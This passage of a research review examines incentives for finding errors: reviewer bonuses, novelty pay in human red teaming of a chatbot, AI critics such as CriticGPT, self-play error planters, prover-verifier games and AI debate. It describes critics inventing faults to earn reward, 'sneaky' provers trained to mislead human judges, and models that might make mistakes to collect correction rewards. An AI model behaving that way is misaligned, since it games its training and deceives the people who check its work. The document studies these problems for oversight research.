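The theorem assumes that careful reviews tend to score higher, which is a strong assumption when errors are rare. If careful reviewers could stand out on only one question in ten, Δp_min would fall to about 0.022 and the bonus would have to exceed $457. This problem did not arise in KINA, whose reviewers sent back or rejected around half of all submissions.

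### Whether the bar stops collusion

Jin and colleagues argue that the bar defends against collusion, because if two reviewers agree to be lazy and split the bonus, the winning score will be too low and neither will get it. Whether this works depends on how high the bar is. It fails in the example above, where both reviewers are better off if both are careless. At least one of two careless reviewers clears the bar 61% of the time, so each can expect about $15 from a $50 bonus. Two careful reviewers can each expect about $21, or $11 after the cost of their effort.

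The theorem still holds in this example, because either reviewer could gain $2.50 by secretly being careful. But the theorem covers only reviewers who choose independently, and two who trust each other might keep to the deal. The organiser could remove the temptation only by raising the bar above 74 or the bonus above $80. With the bar at 74, when both reviewers are careful, each wins the bonus only 27% of the time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out collusion among reviewers who meet repeatedly, and say that KINA relies on audits to deter it.

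The bar also depends on how the organiser scores a review. Jin and colleagues describe the score as a weighted sum of marks on the six criteria, which reviewers also use to mark the questions. If a reviewer's own marks counted as the score, the bonus would go to the more generous reviewer, and two colluding reviewers could clear any bar by giving high marks. The scheme therefore needs somebody else to judge the reviews who can tell a good review from a bad one.

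The audits cover only approved questions, so reviewers risk no penalty for rejecting a sound one. Two reviewers who want to avoid trouble could therefore reject anything doubtful.

### What KINA's logs show

Jin and colleagues compared the roughly 1,000 questions from a flat-pay pilot with those submitted later, under the bonus and the audits.

| | Flat pay | Bonus and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted questions that reviewers sent back or rejected | 41% | 58% |
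| Flaws that one reviewer found and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Approved questions that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

What the researchers call the rate of caught flaws (first row) rose by 17 percentage points, while the share of approved questions that failed an audit fell by a factor of about 2.5. The second row suggests that the two reviewers more often found the same flaws, as they would if both were working harder. All three changes are in the direction the theorem predicts.

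But the tournament may not have caused them. The bonus, the bar, the audits and the penalties were all introduced together, and the audits and penalties might have made reviewers careful by themselves. For example, in an extension of Jin and colleagues' model, careless reviewers risk losing future work, and that risk can replace part of the bonus. If being careful protects future work worth $4 per question, the bonus in the example needs to exceed only about $27 instead of $46. If it protects work worth more than $10 per question, no bonus is necessary.

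Reviewers may also have gained experience, the mix of reviewers may have shifted, and later questions may have been better or worse than earlier ones. Jin and colleagues say they cannot rule out such trends and that the comparison does not prove cause and effect. To isolate the tournament's effect, an organiser could randomly assign questions to four groups over the same period: flat pay, flat pay with audits, the bonus alone, and the bonus with audits.

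Better reviewing alone probably does not explain the whole increase in the first row. Under flat pay, reviewers approved 59% of submissions, and 8.7% of those failed an audit, or about 5% of all submissions. If the audits were accurate, catching every one of these flaws would have raised the first row from 41% to only 46%. The remaining 12 points need another explanation, such as worse submissions, stricter standards or more false alarms.

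Alternatively, the audits may have missed many flaws. After the expert review, AI models and people checked KINA's questions further, and about a third needed at least one more round of repair. Typical problems were ambiguous explanations and answer options that did not fit the question's context. Some of these defects might not count as errors under the audit's rules, but the number of repairs casts doubt on 3.4% as the share of approved questions that were flawed.

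The 8.7% audit figure for flat pay is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues say the pilot had no audits, so the figure presumably comes from a later check. If they checked 5 to 10% of the roughly 590 approved questions, they found only about three to five flawed ones.

### Paying for faults that nobody else has found

When several people look for faults at once, they tend to find the same ones. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, ran two experiments that tried to prevent this by paying extra for new discoveries. Red teaming means trying to make an AI model misbehave to expose its weaknesses. The paper is an unfinished draft, and Walter (2026) gives a newer account of both experiments in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*. They recruited 521 and 554 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research.

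Each participant held three conversations with a small language model that had loose safeguards, and tried to get harassing replies from it. A program scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment and from 0 to 1 for novelty, measured by how much the reply's meaning differed from the most similar earlier reply in the same experimental group. Participants saw their scores immediately.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of pay. One group earned a bonus in proportion to the harassment score of their best reply in each conversation. For the other group, the program multiplied the harassment score by a novelty score. Multiplying by a number below 1 also lowers people's pay, and they might make less effort for that reason alone, so the second experiment moved the novelty multiplier to a scale from 1 to 2. For example, a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a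 novelty score of 0.4 earned 80% of the standard bonus without the novelty rule, 32% under the first scale and 112% under the second.

Novelty pay lowered the product of the two scores in both experiments, although the researchers had expected an increase. The table gives averages for the reply with the highest product in each conversation. Novelty is measured from 0 to 1 throughout.

| | First scale: paid for harassment only | First scale: paid for novelty too | Second scale: paid for harassment only | Second scale: paid for novelty too |
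|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Product | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Severity fell by about a quarter, and novelty hardly changed. Low pay can't be the whole explanation, because both results were the same when novelty pay was the more generous scheme. Participants on novelty pay sent slightly fewer messages than the others under the first pay scale, but about as many under the second.

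Novelty pay did make participants' own messages more varied in meaning, but only very slightly. Replies that passed a minimum level of harassment were also more novel in most comparisons. Among replies scoring at least 0.5 for harassment, average novelty rose from 0.41 to 0.42 under the first scale and from 0.40 to 0.42 under the second. These comparisons of replies above a threshold are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers selected the replies by an outcome, their harassment score, and the two groups may have produced different kinds of replies above the threshold.

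Rehse and colleagues also compared how much each scheme achieved for the money. For a given amount of bonus pay, novelty pay produced a higher total product of harassment and novelty under the first scale but a lower one under the second. The first result follows almost entirely from the pay rule. Under that scale, the bonus is proportional to the product, so each unit of bonus buys exactly one unit of the product. The other group earns the same rate for harassment alone, which is never less than the product because the novelty score is at most 1. The table's averages imply that a unit of bonus bought at most about 0.4 units of the product from that group. The first scale therefore saved money because it paid people less, even though they found less. The comparison also leaves out each participant's fixed fee, which matters when each person achieves less.

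Novelty pay might work better if participants knew where to look. Rehse and colleagues point out that participants can tell from the score that a reply resembles an earlier one, but not which areas nobody has explored. Participants also had to pursue two goals at once, when many found even the first one hard. In both experiments, the better-performing half of participants produced nearly all of the total, with or without novelty pay.

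Walter recommends choosing skilled participants and rewarding novelty only in faults that meet a minimum severity. This minimum would play the same role as KINA's bar. Neither experiment paid people under such a rule, so it is unclear whether participants would aim for faults that are both severe and novel or find the task even harder.

### Paying people to question an AI system's answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person may accept an AI system's answer to save effort, even when they know that their own judgement is better. Suppose a person earns γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one, and that working out the answer costs λ in effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting the AI's answer pays when

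P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing 1.2 pence. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of any AI system that is right at least 60% of the time. To remove this incentive to rely on a less accurate system, the organiser can add a bonus of λ/P_H, here 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 pence, for each correct answer that the person works out alone.

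Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses of this kind on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw an AI system's answer and how confident it was. They could accept the answer or choose one themselves from 16 categories. The researchers assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes, all with the same maximum of £1.80:

- **Standard pay:** 6 pence for each correct answer.
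- **Fixed bonus:** 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence if the participant chose it independently.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence for an independent one, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
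| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer alone but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often, but accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that many people collected the fixed bonus by choosing to answer alone and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. Some of them must have honestly agreed with the AI, since people also did this under standard pay, which had no bonus. But they did it more than twice as often with the fixed bonus, and several participants said they had done it for the money.

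An organiser who pays for independent checks has the same problem if checkers can see each other's verdicts. The organiser of this experiment could have hidden the AI's answer until people had given their own, but people would then have had to work through every picture, including those on which the AI was reliable.

The targeted bonus did better, especially on pictures where people usually beat the AI. Its effect on overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, although Holstein and colleagues report that it was statistically significant. They put the difference at 0.09 standard deviations, with a t-statistic of 5.04, but with 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5. They gave more weight to participants with more consistent results, and their calculation seems to have treated these weights as extra participants. The gain on pictures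 where people usually beat the AI, at 0.25 standard deviations, would not normally be significant either. The fall in reliance on the AI is large enough to be significant however the weights are treated.

The targeted bonus produced the highest accuracy but slowed people down. Participants reported more mental strain than those on standard pay and completed about two fewer pictures within the time limit. Multiplying the number of pictures by accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay and 17.0 with the fixed bonus.

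## Experiments with AI critics

Training changes an AI critic itself, so what the critic learns depends on exactly what the reward pays for.

### What the reward has to contain

To train a critic, a developer needs outputs that contain errors, a reward for each real error reported, a penalty for false alarms, and a way to decide which reports are true. The errors can be planted or natural, but somebody has to find the natural ones before they can be used for training.

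The penalty for false alarms affects which bugs a critic should report. Suppose a program has 20 lines, of which two are 90% likely to contain a bug, two are 60% likely and sixteen are 5% likely. The critic scores 1 point for each real bug it reports and loses a fixed penalty for each false alarm. Reporting a line then raises the critic's expected score if the chance that the line contains a bug exceeds penalty / (1 + penalty).

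| Penalty for a false alarm | Lines worth reporting | Real bugs reported, on average | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty for false alarms, the critic does best by reporting every line, and about four in five of its reports are false. It can also gain by making up faults in lines that look fine, because the judge may accept some of them. If the judge accepts one made-up fault in ten, the critic gains an average of 0.1 per made-up fault when there is no penalty, but loses 0.8 when the penalty is 1.

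Training also needs some sound outputs, or the critic could do well by calling everything flawed.

### CriticGPT and its predecessor

OpenAI's first critics learned from example critiques, without a reward of this kind. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes how these critics helped people judge summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. People who saw eight AI-written critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws in AI-written summaries than people who saw none. Human writers had planted subtle flaws in other summaries. People noticed 27% of these flaws without critiques and 45% with them.

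The models were also better at recognizing that one of their own answers was flawed than at describing what was wrong with it. This gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A critic may therefore be able to detect more errors than it reports.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors and reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews short computer programs:

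1. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
3. They rated three AI critiques of the program alongside their own description. Their instructions favoured critiques that were accurate, complete and concise, and that avoided trivial complaints.
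4. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT is therefore penalized for false alarms only to the extent that contractors notice invented bugs and give those critiques lower ratings. When CriticGPT is in use, a search procedure gives more direct control over false alarms. It generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

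Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, and in more than 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more planted bugs than the paid reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but they wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes did not know the software library involved. Ordinary ChatGPT also outperformed the reviewers, so critic training does not explain all of CriticGPT's advantage over them. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT on planted bugs.

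CriticGPT still invented more problems than the human reviewers did, though fewer than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues therefore tried teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. The teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. Other contractors preferred them to an unassisted person's critique 60% of the time. Team members mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so they contributed more by judging its comments than by finding bugs themselves. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that invented bugs sometimes led people to rate answers wrongly.

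Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse than those trained with them, probably because raters often disagreed about a critique when they had no known bug to compare it with. But CriticGPT also learned from the planted bugs not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among them.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. About three in four of these reports therefore did not persuade the reader of a serious problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers, but part of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

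An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct and could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic had too little computing power for the task. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce each correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the flaw.

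CriticGPT's successor, the code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe, can open the whole codebase and run code. In a test with GPT-5, this access helped the model catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. With the same amount of computing, the reviewer finds a smaller share of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. One possible reason is that the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model.

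### Checking the critic's reasons

If training rewards only the verdict, a critic can earn full marks for rejecting a flawed proof because of a fault that does not exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this weakness in their own first design. Their critic lists the problems in a mathematical proof and scores it 1 if it is sound, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. Experts had scored the training proofs in the same way. As long as the critique followed the required format, its reward was

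1 − |critic's score − experts' score|

If a proof has a fatal gap on page two, the critic can invent an error on page one, give the proof a 0 and still receive the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of earlier critiques to train a second checker, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The critic's new reward is the old one multiplied by the second checker's rating, so an invented fault earns nothing if the second checker detects it. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores remained as accurate as before. However, the second checker produced these ratings, so the critic may partly have learned to get high ratings from that checker rather than to report faults more accurately.

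Mathematicians provided more independent evidence by grading proofs from an AI author that learned from this critic. The author solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 candidate proofs, ran 64 critiques of each, and revised for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 critiques. The results show that the critic was good enough to train an author and select its best proofs, but they don't measure its *q* or *f*.

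The second checker also reduced the need for experts. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without them. It generated many critiques of each proof and ran several second checks on every critique that reported a fault. If the checks confirmed no fault, it labelled the proof sound. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method cannot detect an error that every critique misses.

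Later systems also use human-written critiques to reward good reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critic earns a reward of 1 for choosing the better of two answers. It can earn a bonus for the quality of its critique only if it chooses correctly. In *EnGRICH* (2026), one model lists the key points that a good critique should cover, and another checks the critic's work against the list.

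Critics still often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test on advanced mathematical proofs, compares each critic's reasons with experts' notes. When rejections counted only if the reasons were also right, the share of flawed proofs that models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 55.8%. Two others accepted more than 95% of sound proofs but caught fewer than a third of the flawed ones.

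### A test set with known errors

FindTheFlaws, a collection from Recchia and colleagues, tests these two skills separately in other fields. It contains worked answers in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. Experts have either confirmed that each answer is sound or marked its flaws. A model must say whether the answer is flawed and, if so, name the flaw. Recchia and colleagues measure the first skill by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model accepts flawed answers or rejects sound ones.

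| Material | Spotting flawed work (F1): best model | Spotting flawed work (F1): expert | Naming the flaw: best model | Naming the flaw: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

The best models matched or beat the experts on most of these measures. But the medical expert was a single clinician, and a panel might have done better. Another AI model judged whether each explanation matched the expert's, so some of the percentages for naming the flaw may be inaccurate. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and current ones probably score higher.

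Recchia and colleagues also selected arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and human experts in 26%. Experts may disagree about what counts as the flaw in such an argument, which would lower both figures. But a second checker like Shao and colleagues' has to catch this kind of mistake, and so does any judge who decides whether to reward a critic.

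### Training against a model that hides errors

Paying contractors to plant errors is expensive, and later critics may catch bugs that current ones miss. A developer can instead train a second model to plant the errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same small model. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution to include an error. The other is a critic that judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the error, it scores +1 and the generator scores −1. If it misses the error, the scores are reversed.

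The generator could cheat by making harmless changes, which the critic would correctly accept. To prevent this, a third model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The change counts as a real error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered version never does. Otherwise the generator is penalised. In a trial without the penalty, only 12% of the generator's changes ruined the solution, compared with 34% by the end of the full training.

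The critic's training also included correct steps. On ProcessBench, a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty steps, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of the game and 77.7% after two. Results are less simple on two other sets of human-labelled steps, PRM800K and DeltaBench. DeltaBench has longer chains of reasoning.

| | PRM800K: faulty steps caught | PRM800K: correct steps flagged | DeltaBench: faulty steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps flagged |
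|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74% | 32% | 64% | 54% |
| After one round | 86% | 41% | 49% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 77% | 25% | 53% | 32% |

Average accuracy rose on both sets, mainly because the critic raised fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench it caught fewer errors after the game than before. If only 2% of steps were faulty, about 94% of the warnings from a critic with the final PRM800K detection and false-alarm rates would be wrong.

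The generator and critic also have to be reasonably evenly matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the improved critic only 13% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then matched the generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and training on those games brought accuracy to 77.7%. This is probably because a model learns most from comparing its successes with its failures. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) notes that a common form of reinforcement learning gets no signal from a group of attempts if they all pass or all fail.

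*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trained a single model to plant software bugs and then fix them. When the instructions simply asked for bugs, the model soon produced almost only superficial one-line changes, which taught it little. Instructions to remove large pieces of code or draw on the project's past changes worked better. Training with fresh bugs was also more effective than training on a fixed set from earlier rounds.

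*SWE-growth* (2026) trains the bug planter as well and adds a stronger "teacher" model. In one software project, the teacher fixed the untrained planter's bug in one of four attempts and the trained planter's bug in all four. The student fixed each bug twice. The trained planter's bug was more useful because it gave the student more of the teacher's repairs to learn from. These experiments measure repair, so they are only indirect evidence about critics.

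### Making answers easier to check

An opponent that hides errors can also help train the author. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to play both a helpful and a sneaky prover on grade-school mathematics problems. The helpful prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier model, and the sneaky prover earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced it. They trained the verifier using the known answers to the problems.

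Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions, so clarity that helped a small model also helped people. But they became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the training also produced a model that was better at misleading them. The helpful solutions were correct less often than those of a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% and 80%.

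Kim and Lee avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", learns to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier can check them. Training penalises the translator if it changes the final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary game. The ordinary model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and Lee also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

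Newer models can resist some deception without any such training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet was also told that Haiku was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, though the difference could be due to chance. A model trained to deceive Haiku, rather than only instructed to defend wrong answers, might succeed more often.

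### Making mistakes in order to correct them

A reward for correcting errors can give a model a reason to make them, much as a pupil might add spelling mistakes to a first draft if the teacher graded only the improvements. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to reconsider their answers to scientific questions, using a reward with four parts:

- a large reward for changing a wrong answer to a right one
- a smaller reward for keeping a right answer
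- a large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one
- a small penalty for staying wrong

The rewards are meant to encourage useful corrections without teaching the model to change its answers regardless of whether they are wrong. But if, for example, a correction earns 1 and keeping a right answer earns 0.3, a model that can answer correctly the first time would earn more by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it.

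A model rewarded for correcting its own answers could learn to make easy mistakes first, but only if training reinforces the original mistake as well as the correction. Ordinary chatbot training gives some protection against this because it usually scores only the latest reply. The protection could fail if a developer trains each version of a model on conversations that the previous version produced. Conversations in which one version made easy mistakes and then corrected them would give the next version more mistakes to correct, and the habit could spread over many rounds. This is a hypothesis without experimental support.

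The closest observation is that bugs shrank to one line when a single model both planted and repaired them. But the researchers had asked for those bugs, so the result doesn't show that a model would plant them unasked. Shao and colleagues observed a problem closer to the opposite. When they asked their AI author to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws.

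Their remedy also avoids rewarding planted mistakes. The author's reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. A badly flawed proof gets 0.24 if the author accurately describes what is wrong with it and 0 if the author calls it correct. The author therefore gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and the highest for avoiding it.

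### Prizes promised in a prompt

An organiser who cannot retrain a model might offer it a prize. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested such offers on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and copying distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions.

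Models promised $0.50 for each correct answer got 68.6% right, compared with 68.1% for models told there would be no payment and 68.5% for models whose instructions didn't mention money. These differences are well within what chance would produce. The promise also made no difference when the instructions asked the model to act as a human participant.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that a language model has no effort to adjust, because its design fixes how much computation each query receives. That is too strong for models that can vary how long they reason before answering. The experiment left these models little room to try harder, since it set their reasoning effort to "high" where possible and limited every response to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. None of the tasks involved finding errors, and the models never received any money. The result is good evidence that merely promising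 money doesn't improve performance on short tasks, but weaker evidence about a long search for errors.

A small tournament in May 2025 did pay out. Its organisers offered several AI models shares of $100 for evidence that they were misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour differed from what their developers intended. Each model's share was to depend on how important its evidence was relative to the others'. The models could also suggest how the organisers should spend the money.

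The organisers asked each model five times, and only two models reported a problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported once that users could prompt it to write biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems all five times, including invented facts, its ability to write propaganda and its pursuit of the bounty. The organisers accepted all six reports as valid but minor, and divided the money equally. They made a donation to AI safety research for Gemini 2.5 Pro and, at Gemini 2.0 Flash's request, ran a test for stereotypes, which found a moderate bias.

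The reports revealed little that was new. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic described some of the same faults but called them limitations, so the results may partly reflect different definitions of misalignment. Rewarding the most important evidence also gives a model a reason to exaggerate, as Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out in one of its reports. The prize may not have prompted the reports. The tournament had no comparison group without a prize, but the models appeared to respond in much the same way in rehearsals, when the organisers said they would not really pay.

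## Experiments with AI debate

Debate lets the author reply to criticism, while review by a lone critic does not. The theorems about debate assume a judge who makes no mistakes, so only experiments can show how real judges behave.

### The standard trial

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual set-up. Two debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. Each debater argues for one of two answers to a question about the story, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debaters can quote passages from the story, and the judge knows that the quotes are genuine.

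Researchers compare how accurate the judge is after a debate with how accurate the judge is when answering alone or after hearing a single adviser, a setup they call consultancy. In the usual version, a coin toss decides whether the adviser argues for the right answer or the wrong one. In "open consultancy", the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

Whether debate appears to help a judge depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone and 68% of the time after a debate, so debate lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that, with a single adviser instead of a debate, the judge accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. If a coin toss decides which of two answers the adviser defends, the judge is right 65% of the time, and debate appears 3 points better. If the adviser chooses the answer and is right 80% of the time, the judge is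 also right 80% of the time, and debate appears 12 points worse.

### Trials from 2022 to 2024

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier trials. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who could quote a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could also help in this setting, especially after the researchers selected for persuasive arguments. That same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge, but these did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier gains may have come from debaters finding relevant passages for the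 judge rather than helping the judge check an argument.

Early attempts to train models as debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, with a model that learned by debating itself.

### When a critic helps a model judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate could supply the rewards for training a model. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic, which was the same model with different instructions, said whether it agreed. The two then exchanged rebuttals, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from examples of coloured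 grids.

The table shows how often the judge's verdict was correct in four conditions. In this experiment, the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and one adviser | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
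| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, mainly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers, but made no measurable difference to the other two. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and the rebuttals added no detectable benefit. Giving the judge a second adviser instead of a critic did not help.

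Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The first three judges were paired with critics that had this advantage. The last two were not, and they also checked less when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer for itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs of models.

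The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the judge does without debate. Elasky and colleagues measure the gain in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 14.0 points higher with debate than with one adviser. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the gain to 7.3 points, and a stronger judge reduced it to 3.3. With both changes it was 1.9, which could be due to chance. The gain shrank because the judge did better with only an adviser, while its score with debate stayed about the same.

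Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairs of models on mathematics problems in a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 after a debate and 0.68 after hearing one adviser, which they count as a success for debate. But the same judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so the adviser lowered its score and debate did not raise it. The smallest judge scored 5 points lower after a debate than when it saw only the answer.

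A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 can favour debate because judges tend to agree with a lone adviser. If 60% of answers are right and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60% but its macro-F1 is 0.375. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers. A judge can't raise this average just by agreeing more or less often. Balanced accuracy still rose by 13 to 14 points for the three judges that had gained in the original study.

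The same reader also argued that this is not debate, because the critic can agree with the proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues accept that their design is not adversarial. Since one critique gave nearly all the benefit, the study is stronger evidence for AI critics than for debate.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues asked whether a debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed may believe that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. In each experiment, about half the judges began with the correct general belief and the rest with the false one.

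Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Five experiments with 507 people tested a single adviser, two forms of debate, and group discussions after a debate, either among people or between a person and two AI models. Each person judged only one topic.

In the main debate experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With one adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but this result could be due to chance.

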